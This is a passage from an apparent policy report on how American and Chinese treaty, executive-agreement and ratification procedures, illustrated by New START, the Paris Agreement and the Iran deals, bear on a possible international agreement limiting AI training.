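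Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee said Obama had broken his promise and tried to block money for carrying out the treaty, while Reif, whose organisation favours arms control, blamed House Republicans for the cuts. The administration had warned in November 2010 that its figures were not "fixed in stone". Modernisation has nonetheless outlasted the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating and modernising all American nuclear forces could cost more than $95 billion a year.

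A president can promise only to ask for money, because Congress decides how much to spend. Senators who remember New START might refuse to approve an AI agreement until Congress passed the funding they wanted. In 1963, 1972 and 2010, presidents also won support by promising to build weapons that the agreement still allowed, but it is less clear what a president could offer senators for an AI agreement. More government computing power would be an obvious equivalent, but it would make a limit on training easier to break later, and China might object for that reason.

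### Success in a divided Senate, or a warning

Of the 39 Republicans who voted, 13 supported the treaty, although their leader, Mitch McConnell, and his deputy opposed it. For optimists, this suggests that a president can still win over part of the other party with military support, respected witnesses and a willingness to bargain.

But Obama's party began with 58 votes. In an evenly split Senate, a president whose party was united would need 17 of the other party's 50 senators, slightly more than a third. From January 2027 a Republican president would need 23 of the 56 Democrats, even with every Republican in favour. If a third of the Democrats supported an agreement, it would fall about four votes short. Opinion on AI may not follow party lines as closely as opinion on nuclear weapons did, which could make those votes easier or harder to win.

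Pessimists are right that even a modest follow-on treaty took a long time to get through the Senate, more than seven months. Little of that time went on formal procedure, since the committee finished its hearings in July and the floor debate took place in December. But Obama probably could not have won in September, before he had improved his offer on modernisation. His large financial concession looks less serious than they suggest, because he already wanted part of the spending and Congress did not provide all of it.

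New START was also easier to approve than an AI agreement would be. Senators had two decades of experience with this kind of treaty, and the armed forces knew from earlier inspections what they could verify. An AI agreement would have neither advantage, so it may take longer than the 37 weeks New START took from signing to Senate approval.

### "Only" by treaty: what the Senate's statement can do

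The resolution of ratification contains 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations, which differ in legal force. The conditions are "binding upon the President". The understandings had to appear in the document that the United States gave Russia when it ratified the treaty. The declarations "express the intent of the Senate".

Most of the conditions require reports, consultations or certifications. Before the treaty could take effect, for example, Obama had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. If Congress provided less money than the ten-year plan called for, he had to explain within 60 days how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty. The committee had proposed only ten conditions, along with a declaration urging talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons. The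 Senate turned that declaration into a condition that the United States seek such talks within a year.

The most important statement for later agreements is a declaration that further agreements limiting American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power of the President". The committee's report described this as "nothing more than what is already established law" and cited the statute on arms limits. That is wrong, because the statute also allows Congress to authorise such an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did for SALT I.

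The second route remains open because a declaration only states the Senate's views, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and the Senate cannot repeal part of a statute by itself. The declaration also does not bind later senators, so the Senate could change its position and pass a bill approving an arms limit.

The declaration still matters politically. It repeats a position the Senate took in 1997, and opponents of a bill could cite both statements as evidence that the president was avoiding the two-thirds vote. Under the current filibuster rule, 41 senators who agreed could block the bill. As with the statute, supporters of a limit on AI training could answer that a commercial AI model is not an armament.

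### One extension, two procedures

New START had a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend by up to five years. The Senate approved this option in 2010 with the rest of the treaty. It wanted to vote on any agreement that materially changed the treaty's obligations, but asked only that the president consult it before an extension.

Donald Trump's first administration met with Russia several times in 2020, but it also wanted limits on Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and talks that included China, which declined to take part. When Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, the treaty had 16 days left. Within a week, he and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five-year extension. Biden didn't need a vote in Congress, but Russia treated the extension as an agreement that required its parliament's approval, which both houses gave on 27 January. The extension took effect on 3 February,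 two days before the deadline.

Drafters of an AI agreement could use the same method. Senators may accept a limit of two or three years more easily than a permanent one, and an extension clause would let a president prolong it without returning to the Senate. But senators who wanted a real deadline could consent only on the condition that any extension require a new vote.

### Suspension, expiry and what is left

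In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia would "suspend participation" in the treaty. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in the war. Russian officials said they would observe the limits on weapons but stop exchanging data. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". The United States then withheld its own data and notifications and suspended inspections, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Neither country had inspected the other's bases since the pandemic began in 2020.

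The limits lasted three years without verification, but confidence in them declined. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Without inspections, they had less evidence to settle the matter.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea", but apparently sent no reply before the treaty expired. On the day it expired, he wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending New START. Six days later, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Like the SALT II limits in the 1980s, the New START limits now depend on each government's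 policy, and either government can abandon them without notice.

American officials want the next agreement to include China. In 2026 they proposed that the five long-established nuclear powers notify each other of missile launches and set up a way to communicate in a crisis, but by May the other four had not agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that in November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits on weapons. By December the United States had still not begun arms control negotiations with Russia or China, according to the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

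## The Paris Agreement and the Iran deals: commitments made without a Senate treaty vote

Between 2015 and 2026 the United States made three large commitments to other governments without a Senate treaty vote. Barack Obama settled a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum with Iran to end a war he had started in February. Trump has since abandoned all three, leaving the Paris Agreement twice.

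### Writing a climate agreement that a president could join alone

In 1992 the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention, which set general duties but no binding limits on emissions. The Foreign Relations Committee said that any later agreement with "targets and timetables" would have to come back to the Senate. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would bind the United States to cut emissions without also binding developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators finished that December, set binding limits for the United States but not for developing countries, and Bill Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. When the Paris talks opened in late 2015, Republicans held 54 Senate seats, so binding limits on American emissions had no prospect of getting 67 votes.

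Negotiators therefore made the procedure binding and left the targets to each government. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each country "shall" prepare and communicate an emissions target and submit a new one every five years. Under Article 13, it must report its emissions and let experts review the report. The duty to meet the target is weaker, because a country only has to take domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving it. Obama's target was to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and missing it would not have breached the agreement. A committee oversees compliance but cannot penalise countries that fall short.

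The final draft almost spoiled this arrangement. The text delegates received on 12 December 2015 said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide emission targets, where earlier drafts had said "should". "Shall" would have legally bound the United States to adopt a particular kind of target, and Obama would have struggled to argue that he could accept that duty without the Senate. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not join on those terms. That evening an official read out the change back to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement shortly afterwards.

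Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement. His officials argued that its binding duties built on those in the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved, and that he could carry them out under existing laws such as the Clean Air Act. Critics replied that the committee's 1992 statement covered any agreement built around targets, and that such an important commitment deserved a vote. The officials had the better argument about the text, but the domestic powers they relied on were in dispute. The Supreme Court had suspended Obama's main rule on power-plant emissions in February 2016, before he joined.

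Governments could write an AI agreement the same way, requiring each country to publish a limit for its own companies and report on training runs, but not binding it to keep to the limit. A president would still need legal authority to collect the reports from developers. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require them, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

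### Two entries and two exits

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | Kerry signs the Paris Agreement |
| 3 September 2016 | The United States deposits its acceptance, which Obama had signed on 29 August |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement enters into force |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal takes effect |
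| 20 January 2021 | Biden accepts the agreement again |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
| 27 January 2025 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The Paris Agreement could enter into force only after 55 countries responsible for at least 55 percent of global emissions had joined. Obama waited until September 2016 to join alongside China, whose legislature had just ratified the agreement. Their joining helped bring it into force four days before Trump won his first election.

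Trump's first exit from the Paris Agreement took more than three years because Article 28 barred countries from giving notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. By the second exit the three years had passed, so only the one-year wait applied. In 2017, while the United States was still a party, Trump immediately stopped work towards Obama's target. This did not breach the agreement because the target was not binding.

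A third entry into the Paris Agreement would be harder. In his second term, Trump also withdrew from the 1992 convention, as Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith notes in Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal*. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still cover rejoining. A bill introduced the day after the second withdrawal took effect would require the Senate's consent before the United States entered or re-entered any climate agreement. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee the same day, according to Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no further action.

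### Why the 2015 Iran deal was only a political commitment

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany on 14 July 2015. The plan limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Its text describes the steps each side would take as "voluntary measures". Nobody signed it, and the State Department later told a member of Congress that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

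Obama could not have got the Iran nuclear deal through the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators, more than enough to defeat a treaty, published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". That July, a congressman asked Kerry why the deal was not a treaty, and Kerry answered that passing one had become "physically impossible".

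Obama also did not need a new law to provide the sanctions relief he had promised. Most of the sanctions statutes allowed a president to waive them on grounds of national security or national interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026). Ending the statutory sanctions permanently required legislation, which the United States promised only to "seek" after eight years, or sooner if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

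A non-binding deal also appealed to American negotiators because they expected Iran to cheat. If it did, the United States could reimpose sanctions without having to show that international law allowed it to stop honoring the deal. But a president who merely disliked the deal could reimpose them just as freely.

### The review act, step by step

Congress claimed a role before the talks ended. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015, covers any agreement relating to Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, whether or not it is legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) sets out the procedure:

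1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president sends Congress the text and all related documents. The secretary of state adds an assessment of whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and the president certifies that the agreement serves American non-proliferation goals.
2. Congress has 30 days to review it. For the 2015 deal the act allowed 60, because the text arrived shortly before the summer recess.
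3. Until the review ends, the president may not relax any sanctions that Congress has imposed by statute.
4. Congress can pass a joint resolution approving the agreement, which frees the president to relax sanctions at once, or a resolution disapproving it, which forbids relief under the agreement. If Congress does neither, the president may go ahead when the period ends.

A resolution of disapproval follows the ordinary rules for a bill, including the Senate's 60-vote rule, and the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, either 34 senators or 146 House members can save an agreement.

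In September 2015 a majority of both chambers opposed the Iran deal. Fifty-eight senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, and 42 Democrats and independents voted against. Ending debate required 60 votes, so the resolution never reached Obama's desk. As a treaty, the deal would have needed 67 votes, 25 more than it had, but the review act instead required opponents to assemble a large majority to block it.

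A similar law for AI would make approval much easier, but a review procedure would not by itself give the president new powers. Obama already had authority to waive sanctions, and the review act only postponed his use of it. No existing law gives the president comparable authority to cap what private companies may train, so Congress would have to grant it in the same law.

### The 2018 withdrawal

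Iran carried out its first obligations quickly. It shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and filled a reactor's core with concrete, as Tess Bridgeman recounts in Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*. International inspectors verified these steps in January 2016, and the United States and the European Union suspended their nuclear-related sanctions.

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although inspectors had verified Iran's compliance up to that point. He did not have to give notice or consult Congress. His memorandum gave officials 180 days to restore the sanctions. By 5 November they had restored all of them, adding more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships to the sanctions lists, according to the Congressional Research Service. Negotiators had spent 20 months on the deal, and the United States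 had applied it for just over two years.

Iran then enriched uranium to much higher levels than before. Biden tried to revive the deal but kept Trump's sanctions in place, so the change of president did not restore it. He could rejoin the Paris Agreement just by sending one document to the United Nations, but to revive the nuclear deal he needed Iran to reverse what it had done since 2018 and to believe that the next president would not leave again.

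### The Islamabad memorandum of June 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, Pakistan mediated talks. On 17 June, Trump, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian and Pakistan's prime minister signed a memorandum of understanding (full text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). Both sides declared an end to military operations and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade and to let Iran sell oil immediately, and to end all its sanctions as part of the final deal.

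The wording of the 2026 U.S.-Iran memorandum left unclear whether it was legally binding. Orde Kittrie, who negotiated nuclear agreements with Russia as a State Department lawyer, writes that words such as "undertake" and "agree" usually indicate a binding agreement. But the text lacked the usual closing provisions on settling disputes, amending the agreement and ending it, which suggested that it was non-binding (*Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, International Law and Security Forum). The State Department later reported it to Congress as non-binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

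The review act still applied to it despite that classification, because the act also covers non-binding agreements. Vice President JD Vance said on 18 June that the Justice Department had advised otherwise, and that the administration could temporarily lift sanctions without going to Congress. The administration apparently did not publish that advice or show it to Congress.

Goldsmith had anticipated officials' possible arguments a day earlier, in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. Officials might call the memorandum a mere outline of a later nuclear agreement, but Iran had made two nuclear promises that applied immediately. They might say that Congress had only the 2015 deal in mind. Goldsmith thought this was perhaps their best argument, but the act's main provisions refer to any agreement and do not expire. Officials might also claim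 that the act interfered with the president's power over diplomacy, but he found no support for this in Supreme Court decisions.

The Congressional Research Service was more cautious before the text was published, noting that the act does not define how closely an agreement must relate to Iran's nuclear programme and that one could argue a promise to negotiate falls outside the act. That argument became hard to sustain after publication, because the text included a promise to freeze the programme.

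Arab News' *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress* (2026) reported that the White House sent Congress the memorandum on 18 June. The White House apparently did not send the secretary of state's assessment, the president's certification or the side documents. Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them oral. On 22 June the Treasury issued a licence for sales of Iranian oil. If the act applied, the licence was unlawful when issued, because the ban on relief ran until 18 July.

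### What Congress did about it

Two days before the White House sent the text, Trump said he was willing to submit the deal for review, and many Republicans complained that they knew little about it, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told PBS that he expected "some sort of vote" if the two countries reached a deal. House Democrats Meeks, Smith and Himes wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask when the administration would comply with the review act.

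Congress voted on the war instead. On 23 June the Senate passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran, by 50 votes to 48 with four Republicans in favour. The House had passed it earlier in the month. Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) described the resolution as not legally binding because it did not go to Trump for signature. Gregory Meeks, who sponsored it in the House, said it was binding. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 against measures that take effect without a president's signature, as Defense One (2026) pointed out, so a court would have been unlikely to agree with him.

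The review act was also hard to enforce. Congress could block the sanctions relief only with enough votes to override a veto. A private plaintiff would have had to prove a specific injury that a court could remedy, and Goldsmith doubted that members of Congress could sue at all.

The fighting ended the dispute before any court or Congress could settle it. By 7 July clashes in the Strait of Hormuz had resumed and the Treasury had revoked the oil licence. Trump said the next day that the memorandum was "over", and Iran's foreign ministry declared it "suspended" a week later, according to The Jerusalem Post. The 60 days passed without a final deal.

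Bridgeman agreed that the review act applied, but argued that Congress should repeal it, or at least allow sanctions relief during the review. To obey the act, the president would have had to delay relief he had promised to give immediately by about 35 days, which could have wrecked the ceasefire. Her point would apply to an AI agreement made during an emergency if one side had to act at once in exchange for something the other could not deliver until Congress finished its review. Negotiators could avoid the problem by scheduling both sides' first steps for the end of the review period.

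### Telling Congress afterwards

Congress has no review period for most agreements and relies on being notified of them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally gave the State Department 60 days after a binding agreement entered into force to send Congress its text, if the agreement was made without a Senate treaty vote. It did not cover political commitments such as the 2015 Iran deal.

Congress closed part of that gap with a law passed in December 2022, whose requirements took effect in September 2023. Each month the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of agreements finalised the previous month and explain the legal authority for each. It must report again when an agreement takes effect, and publish most texts within 120 days of that date.

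These rules also apply to "qualifying non-binding instruments". A political commitment qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chairman or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to obtain the arrangement under which El Salvador detained people deported from the United States. By July 2026 the State Department had reported the Islamabad memorandum, an understanding on military AI and many other instruments. For every one, it cited the president's constitutional power to represent the country in foreign affairs as its authority.

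The largest exemption is for non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026) reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit. The exemption could keep an understanding on military AI between two defence ministries out of the monthly reports. Oral commitments may be another gap, because the act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no similar rule for non-binding ones.

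The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its first review of the new system in June 2026. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that the State Department had reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. On average, the late ones appeared 2.3 monthly reports after the one in which they were due. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after officials concluded it. The department missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the texts and legal explanations over four web pages with no way to search them all. GAO made seven recommendations, and the department accepted five.

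Under the department's regulations in the eCFR, departing from the procedure, including by reporting late, does not make an agreement invalid or give anyone grounds to sue. Nixon argues that disclosure is a poor substitute for consent. She suggests that Congress automatically withhold money for carrying out any agreement reported late, and make more use of laws that impose a waiting period before an agreement takes effect. Withholding money would have little effect on an AI agreement that cost the government almost nothing because companies bore most of the burden.

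### Do treaties last longer?

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Treaties as Signaling Devices* (2005) that presidents choose the treaty route partly to show other governments that they are serious. Winning 67 votes takes time and political favours, and a president who intended to abandon the agreement would be unlikely to make that effort. The vote also shows that part of the other party supports the commitment, so the next president is less likely to reverse it. The 47 senators who wrote to Iran in 2015 used much the same point as a threat, warning that the next president could revoke a deal Congress had not approved.

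Presidents have also left Senate-approved treaties on their own. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously. He did not ask Congress to vote. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether Bush had needed their approval. Trump later withdrew the United States from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights.

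| Commitment | Senate treaty vote | Notice needed to leave | How long the United States took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Six months | 1972–2002, almost 30 years |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Yes | Six months | 1988–2019, 31 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | Yes | Six months | 2002–2020, almost 19 years |
| Paris Agreement | No | One year, after a minimum of three | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026, about nine years in total |
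| 2015 Iran deal | No | None | 2016–2018, a little over two years |
| Islamabad memorandum | No | None | June–July 2026, three weeks |

The treaties in this table lasted far longer, although a president could have left any of them in six months. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) found a similar difference between treaties and executive agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. But the Senate's vote may not be the reason treaties lasted longer. Obama avoided the Senate in 2015 and 2016 because Republicans opposed both agreements, and that opposition also led Trump to leave them. If the Senate had narrowly consented to either agreement, Trump would still have had the power to withdraw and probably would still have wanted to.

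US law does little to stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty. The Constitution does not specify how the United States leaves one. Congress and the president often decided together in the nineteenth century, but presidents have withdrawn alone since 1899, and this became normal practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Jimmy Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but Trump ignored the requirement in 2020, and the Justice Department advised that Congress could not restrict the president's power to withdraw.

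In 2023, Congress passed the first statute prohibiting a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. It bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of the Senate or a new law. Congress could add a similar provision to a law approving an AI agreement. A court might be more willing to hear a case if a president defied a clear statute, but the plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury, and nobody has tested the NATO provision.

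Requirements in the agreement and in domestic law may protect it better. Under the Paris Agreement, Trump had to wait more than three years for a formal exit, much longer than any of the three Senate-approved treaties would have required. Implementing legislation also stays in force after a withdrawal unless Congress repeals it or has tied it to membership, so a law requiring licenses for large training runs could outlast the agreement. A president hostile to the law could still enforce it weakly.

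Bypassing the Senate also saves less time than one might expect from the votes it avoids. Obama took 19 weeks to accept the Paris Agreement after Kerry signed it, mostly to coordinate with China, though he could have accepted it the same day. Sanctions relief under the 2015 Iran deal took six months because Iran had to dismantle equipment first. Only the Islamabad memorandum took effect within days, and it provided no way to check Iran's nuclear promises beyond a reference to international supervision of one step. For an AI agreement, installing monitoring could take more time than avoiding a vote saves.

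An interruption could also do lasting damage, because any models companies built while the United States was outside a limit on AI training would still exist after it rejoined. China would have to consider that possibility before accepting a limit that depended on one president staying in office.

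## How China approves international agreements

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (NPC) approves treaties by a simple majority, rather than the two-thirds vote required in the US Senate, and has never publicly rejected one. In 2025 it approved a treaty four weeks after China signed it, but it took almost four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has never voted on two treaties that China signed in the 1990s, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the main United Nations covenant on civil and political rights. The Communist Party's leaders decide when an agreement goes forward, and they rarely explain a delay.

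### Who holds the formal power

China's constitution divides treaty-making among three institutions. According to OSTL, an organisation that studies treaty law, Article 89 lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, conclude treaties. Under Article 67, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". Under Article 81, the president then ratifies them in accordance with that decision. Unlike an American president, China's president has no constitutional power to refuse at that point.

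A short statute, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), or Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, sets out which agreements need the Standing Committee's decision. Article 7 lists six categories:

- political treaties, such as treaties of friendship or peace
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on extradition and judicial assistance
- agreements that are inconsistent with Chinese laws
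- agreements whose parties have decided that ratification is necessary
- other agreements "subject to ratification"

The list does not include arms control or technology. An AI agreement would probably qualify either because it conflicts with existing laws or because its text calls for ratification. American negotiators could therefore ensure a Standing Committee vote by insisting on a ratification clause.

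The State Council can approve many other agreements itself under Article 8, and ministries need only register the most routine ones. Under Article 12, the State Council alone decides whether China joins a multilateral treaty by "acceptance", the method Obama used for the Paris Agreement, if the treaty allows it. China could in principle join a multilateral AI agreement this way without a legislative vote, although an agreement that conflicted with Chinese law would presumably still have to go to the Standing Committee. The law covers only treaties and similar instruments, so a political commitment like the two presidents' November 2026 understanding on military AI seems to need no approval under it.

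Article 19 applies the same procedure to withdrawal. A Chinese leader would need the Standing Committee's approval to withdraw from a ratified treaty, whereas American presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. This requirement offers little protection in practice, because the leaders who would want to withdraw also control the Standing Committee's agenda.

### Regulations since 2023, and a law that has hardly changed

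The State Council added detailed regulations that took effect on 1 January 2023. They expand the list of agreements that must go to the Standing Committee to ten types, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022) adds that the regulations set time limits for officials at several stages, including submitting a signed treaty to the State Council. These limits apply to the executive and do not oblige the Standing Committee to vote by a certain date.

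The legislature has not announced any revision of the 1990 treaty law. The law is not among the 130 projects in the legislature's plan for the term ending in 2028. Such plans need the approval of the party's leaders but are not binding, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, also omits the law. A minor amendment is still possible, because the Standing Committee changed 15 laws in one decision on 6 November 2026 and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) named only one of them, the Emergency Response Law.

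The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 provides that China's treaties may not contravene its constitution. *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), an official opinion on the draft by the legislature's Constitution Office, describes it as the first Chinese law to define the relationship between treaties and the constitution.

### From a negotiating mandate to the president's signature

Much of China's review of an international agreement happens before signature. The foreign ministry, alone or with the ministry responsible for the subject, recommends negotiations and prepares a Chinese draft, and the State Council decides whether to go ahead. If the talks change that draft significantly, officials must take it back to the State Council. Government lawyers also check the text before signature and consult the justice ministry if they find a conflict with Chinese law or an existing treaty. A Chinese signature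 should therefore indicate more agreement within the government than an American one, since a US president can sign a treaty that most senators oppose.

The most recent example of the later steps is the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is to promote international cooperation on AI. The agreement places no limits on AI. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

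After a treaty is signed, the foreign ministry submits the text to the State Council, which reviews it and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC). The Council of Chairpersons, made up of the committee's chairman, vice-chairs and secretary-general, controls the agenda. The *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) require a proposal to arrive at least ten days before a session. The NPC's Foreign Affairs Committee then examines the treaty and may report back during the same session, whereas a draft law normally has to wait for a later session.

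On 4 November the Council of Chairpersons heard the report on the AI agreement and reviewed a draft decision, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). The full NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement two days later, 113 days after the signing. Its decision, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and attaches no conditions.

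Once the Standing Committee has approved an agreement, the president signs the instrument of ratification and the foreign minister countersigns it. The foreign ministry then exchanges it with the other country or deposits it. If the two countries in a bilateral agreement have different domestic procedures, Article 10 of the 1990 law delays entry into force until both have completed them and notified each other. A bilateral agreement with the United States therefore could not take effect before the United States finished its own procedure, however quickly China ratified it.

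### How often the Standing Committee meets

The Standing Committee generally meets every two months, and it held 25 sessions between March 2023 and November 2026. The Council of Chairpersons can add a session when necessary. For a "special need", it can also call an emergency meeting, which is exempt from the ten-day rule.

The committee uses this flexibility. It met twice in February 2026, and the Council of Chairpersons announced the June session only a week before it began, as NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) records. In July 2023 the committee met on a day's notice to remove the foreign minister, Qin Gang. If the party's leaders wanted to approve an AI agreement immediately, they would not have to wait for a regularly scheduled session.

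China has ratified at least one recent agreement within a month of signing it. It signed the convention creating the International Organization for Mediation, a body based in Hong Kong, on 30 May 2025, and the Standing Committee ratified it on 27 June (NPC Observer, 2025). China approved the AI organisation in less than four months, which Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, presented as the country's fastest possible response. But the Standing Committee could have approved it at an earlier session that ended on 28 August, where it ratified an extradition treaty with Hungary, according to Guangming Online's *Roundup* (2026).

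### Where the decision is made

Published rules set out the party's role. Regulations in force since 2023 require officials to report a treaty to the party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests in areas such as diplomacy, the economy or security. A limit on AI training would involve all of these. Under the 2026 legislative plan, lawmakers must also report major questions to the party's central leadership, and the Standing Committee's rules require it to uphold the party's leadership.

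The party's top leaders also run the institutions that share power over treaties. Xi Jinping leads the party, serves as president and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, and Zhao Leji chairs the NPC Standing Committee. All three sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group. Wang Yi, who signed the AI agreement in July, belongs to the wider Politburo. By the time Zhao's committee receives a major treaty, the leaders who could block it have very probably approved it.

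Members of the NPC Standing Committee occasionally resist. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law that would have introduced a fuel tax received 77 votes, one short of a majority of the committee's 154 members, because many members abstained or stayed away. The committee passed the amendment six months later. There is no record of the committee defeating a treaty in a similar way. The fuel tax also mattered much less to the leadership than a major agreement with the United States would.

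How the leaders reach a decision is much harder to establish. The party does not publish minutes of Politburo discussions, so foreign scholars depend on interviews, official writings and the timing of events. The test ban negotiations are one of the better-known cases. China kept testing nuclear weapons while its diplomats negotiated in Geneva, and it asked for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions until June 1996. It carried out its last test on 29 July and signed the treaty in September. That sequence suggests that the leaders let the weapons scientists finish an important series of tests before China signed. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that concern for China's international image helped to persuade leaders to sign despite the military disadvantages. His explanation fits the timing, but it rests partly on interviews that other researchers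 cannot easily check.

### Who might resist limits on AI

The armed forces have the most obvious reason to object. A limit on the largest training runs could slow military uses of AI, and inspectors might learn about data centres that the armed forces also use. The Central Military Commission can submit proposals to the NPC Standing Committee, and its leaders attend the committee's sessions without a vote. They would mainly exert influence through Xi, before an agreement reached the committee. But individual generals may find it hard to oppose him. Xinhua's *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2025) reports that the Standing Committee removed He Weidong as a vice-chairman of the commission in October 2025. It had removed another member, Miao Hua, four months earlier.

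The Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security would probably worry more about inspections than about the limit itself, because foreign visitors could use them to collect intelligence on chips, power supplies or government customers. Americans had a similar worry about inspections of chemical plants in the 1990s.

Industrial officials could support or oppose an agreement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, but it also houses the office that handles China's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it has experience receiving international inspectors. Its political influence is uncertain. The Standing Committee dismissed the ministry's head, Li Lecheng, on the same day it approved the AI organisation. Provincial and city governments that have invested in data centres might also resist, though they cannot make treaties or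 vote on them.

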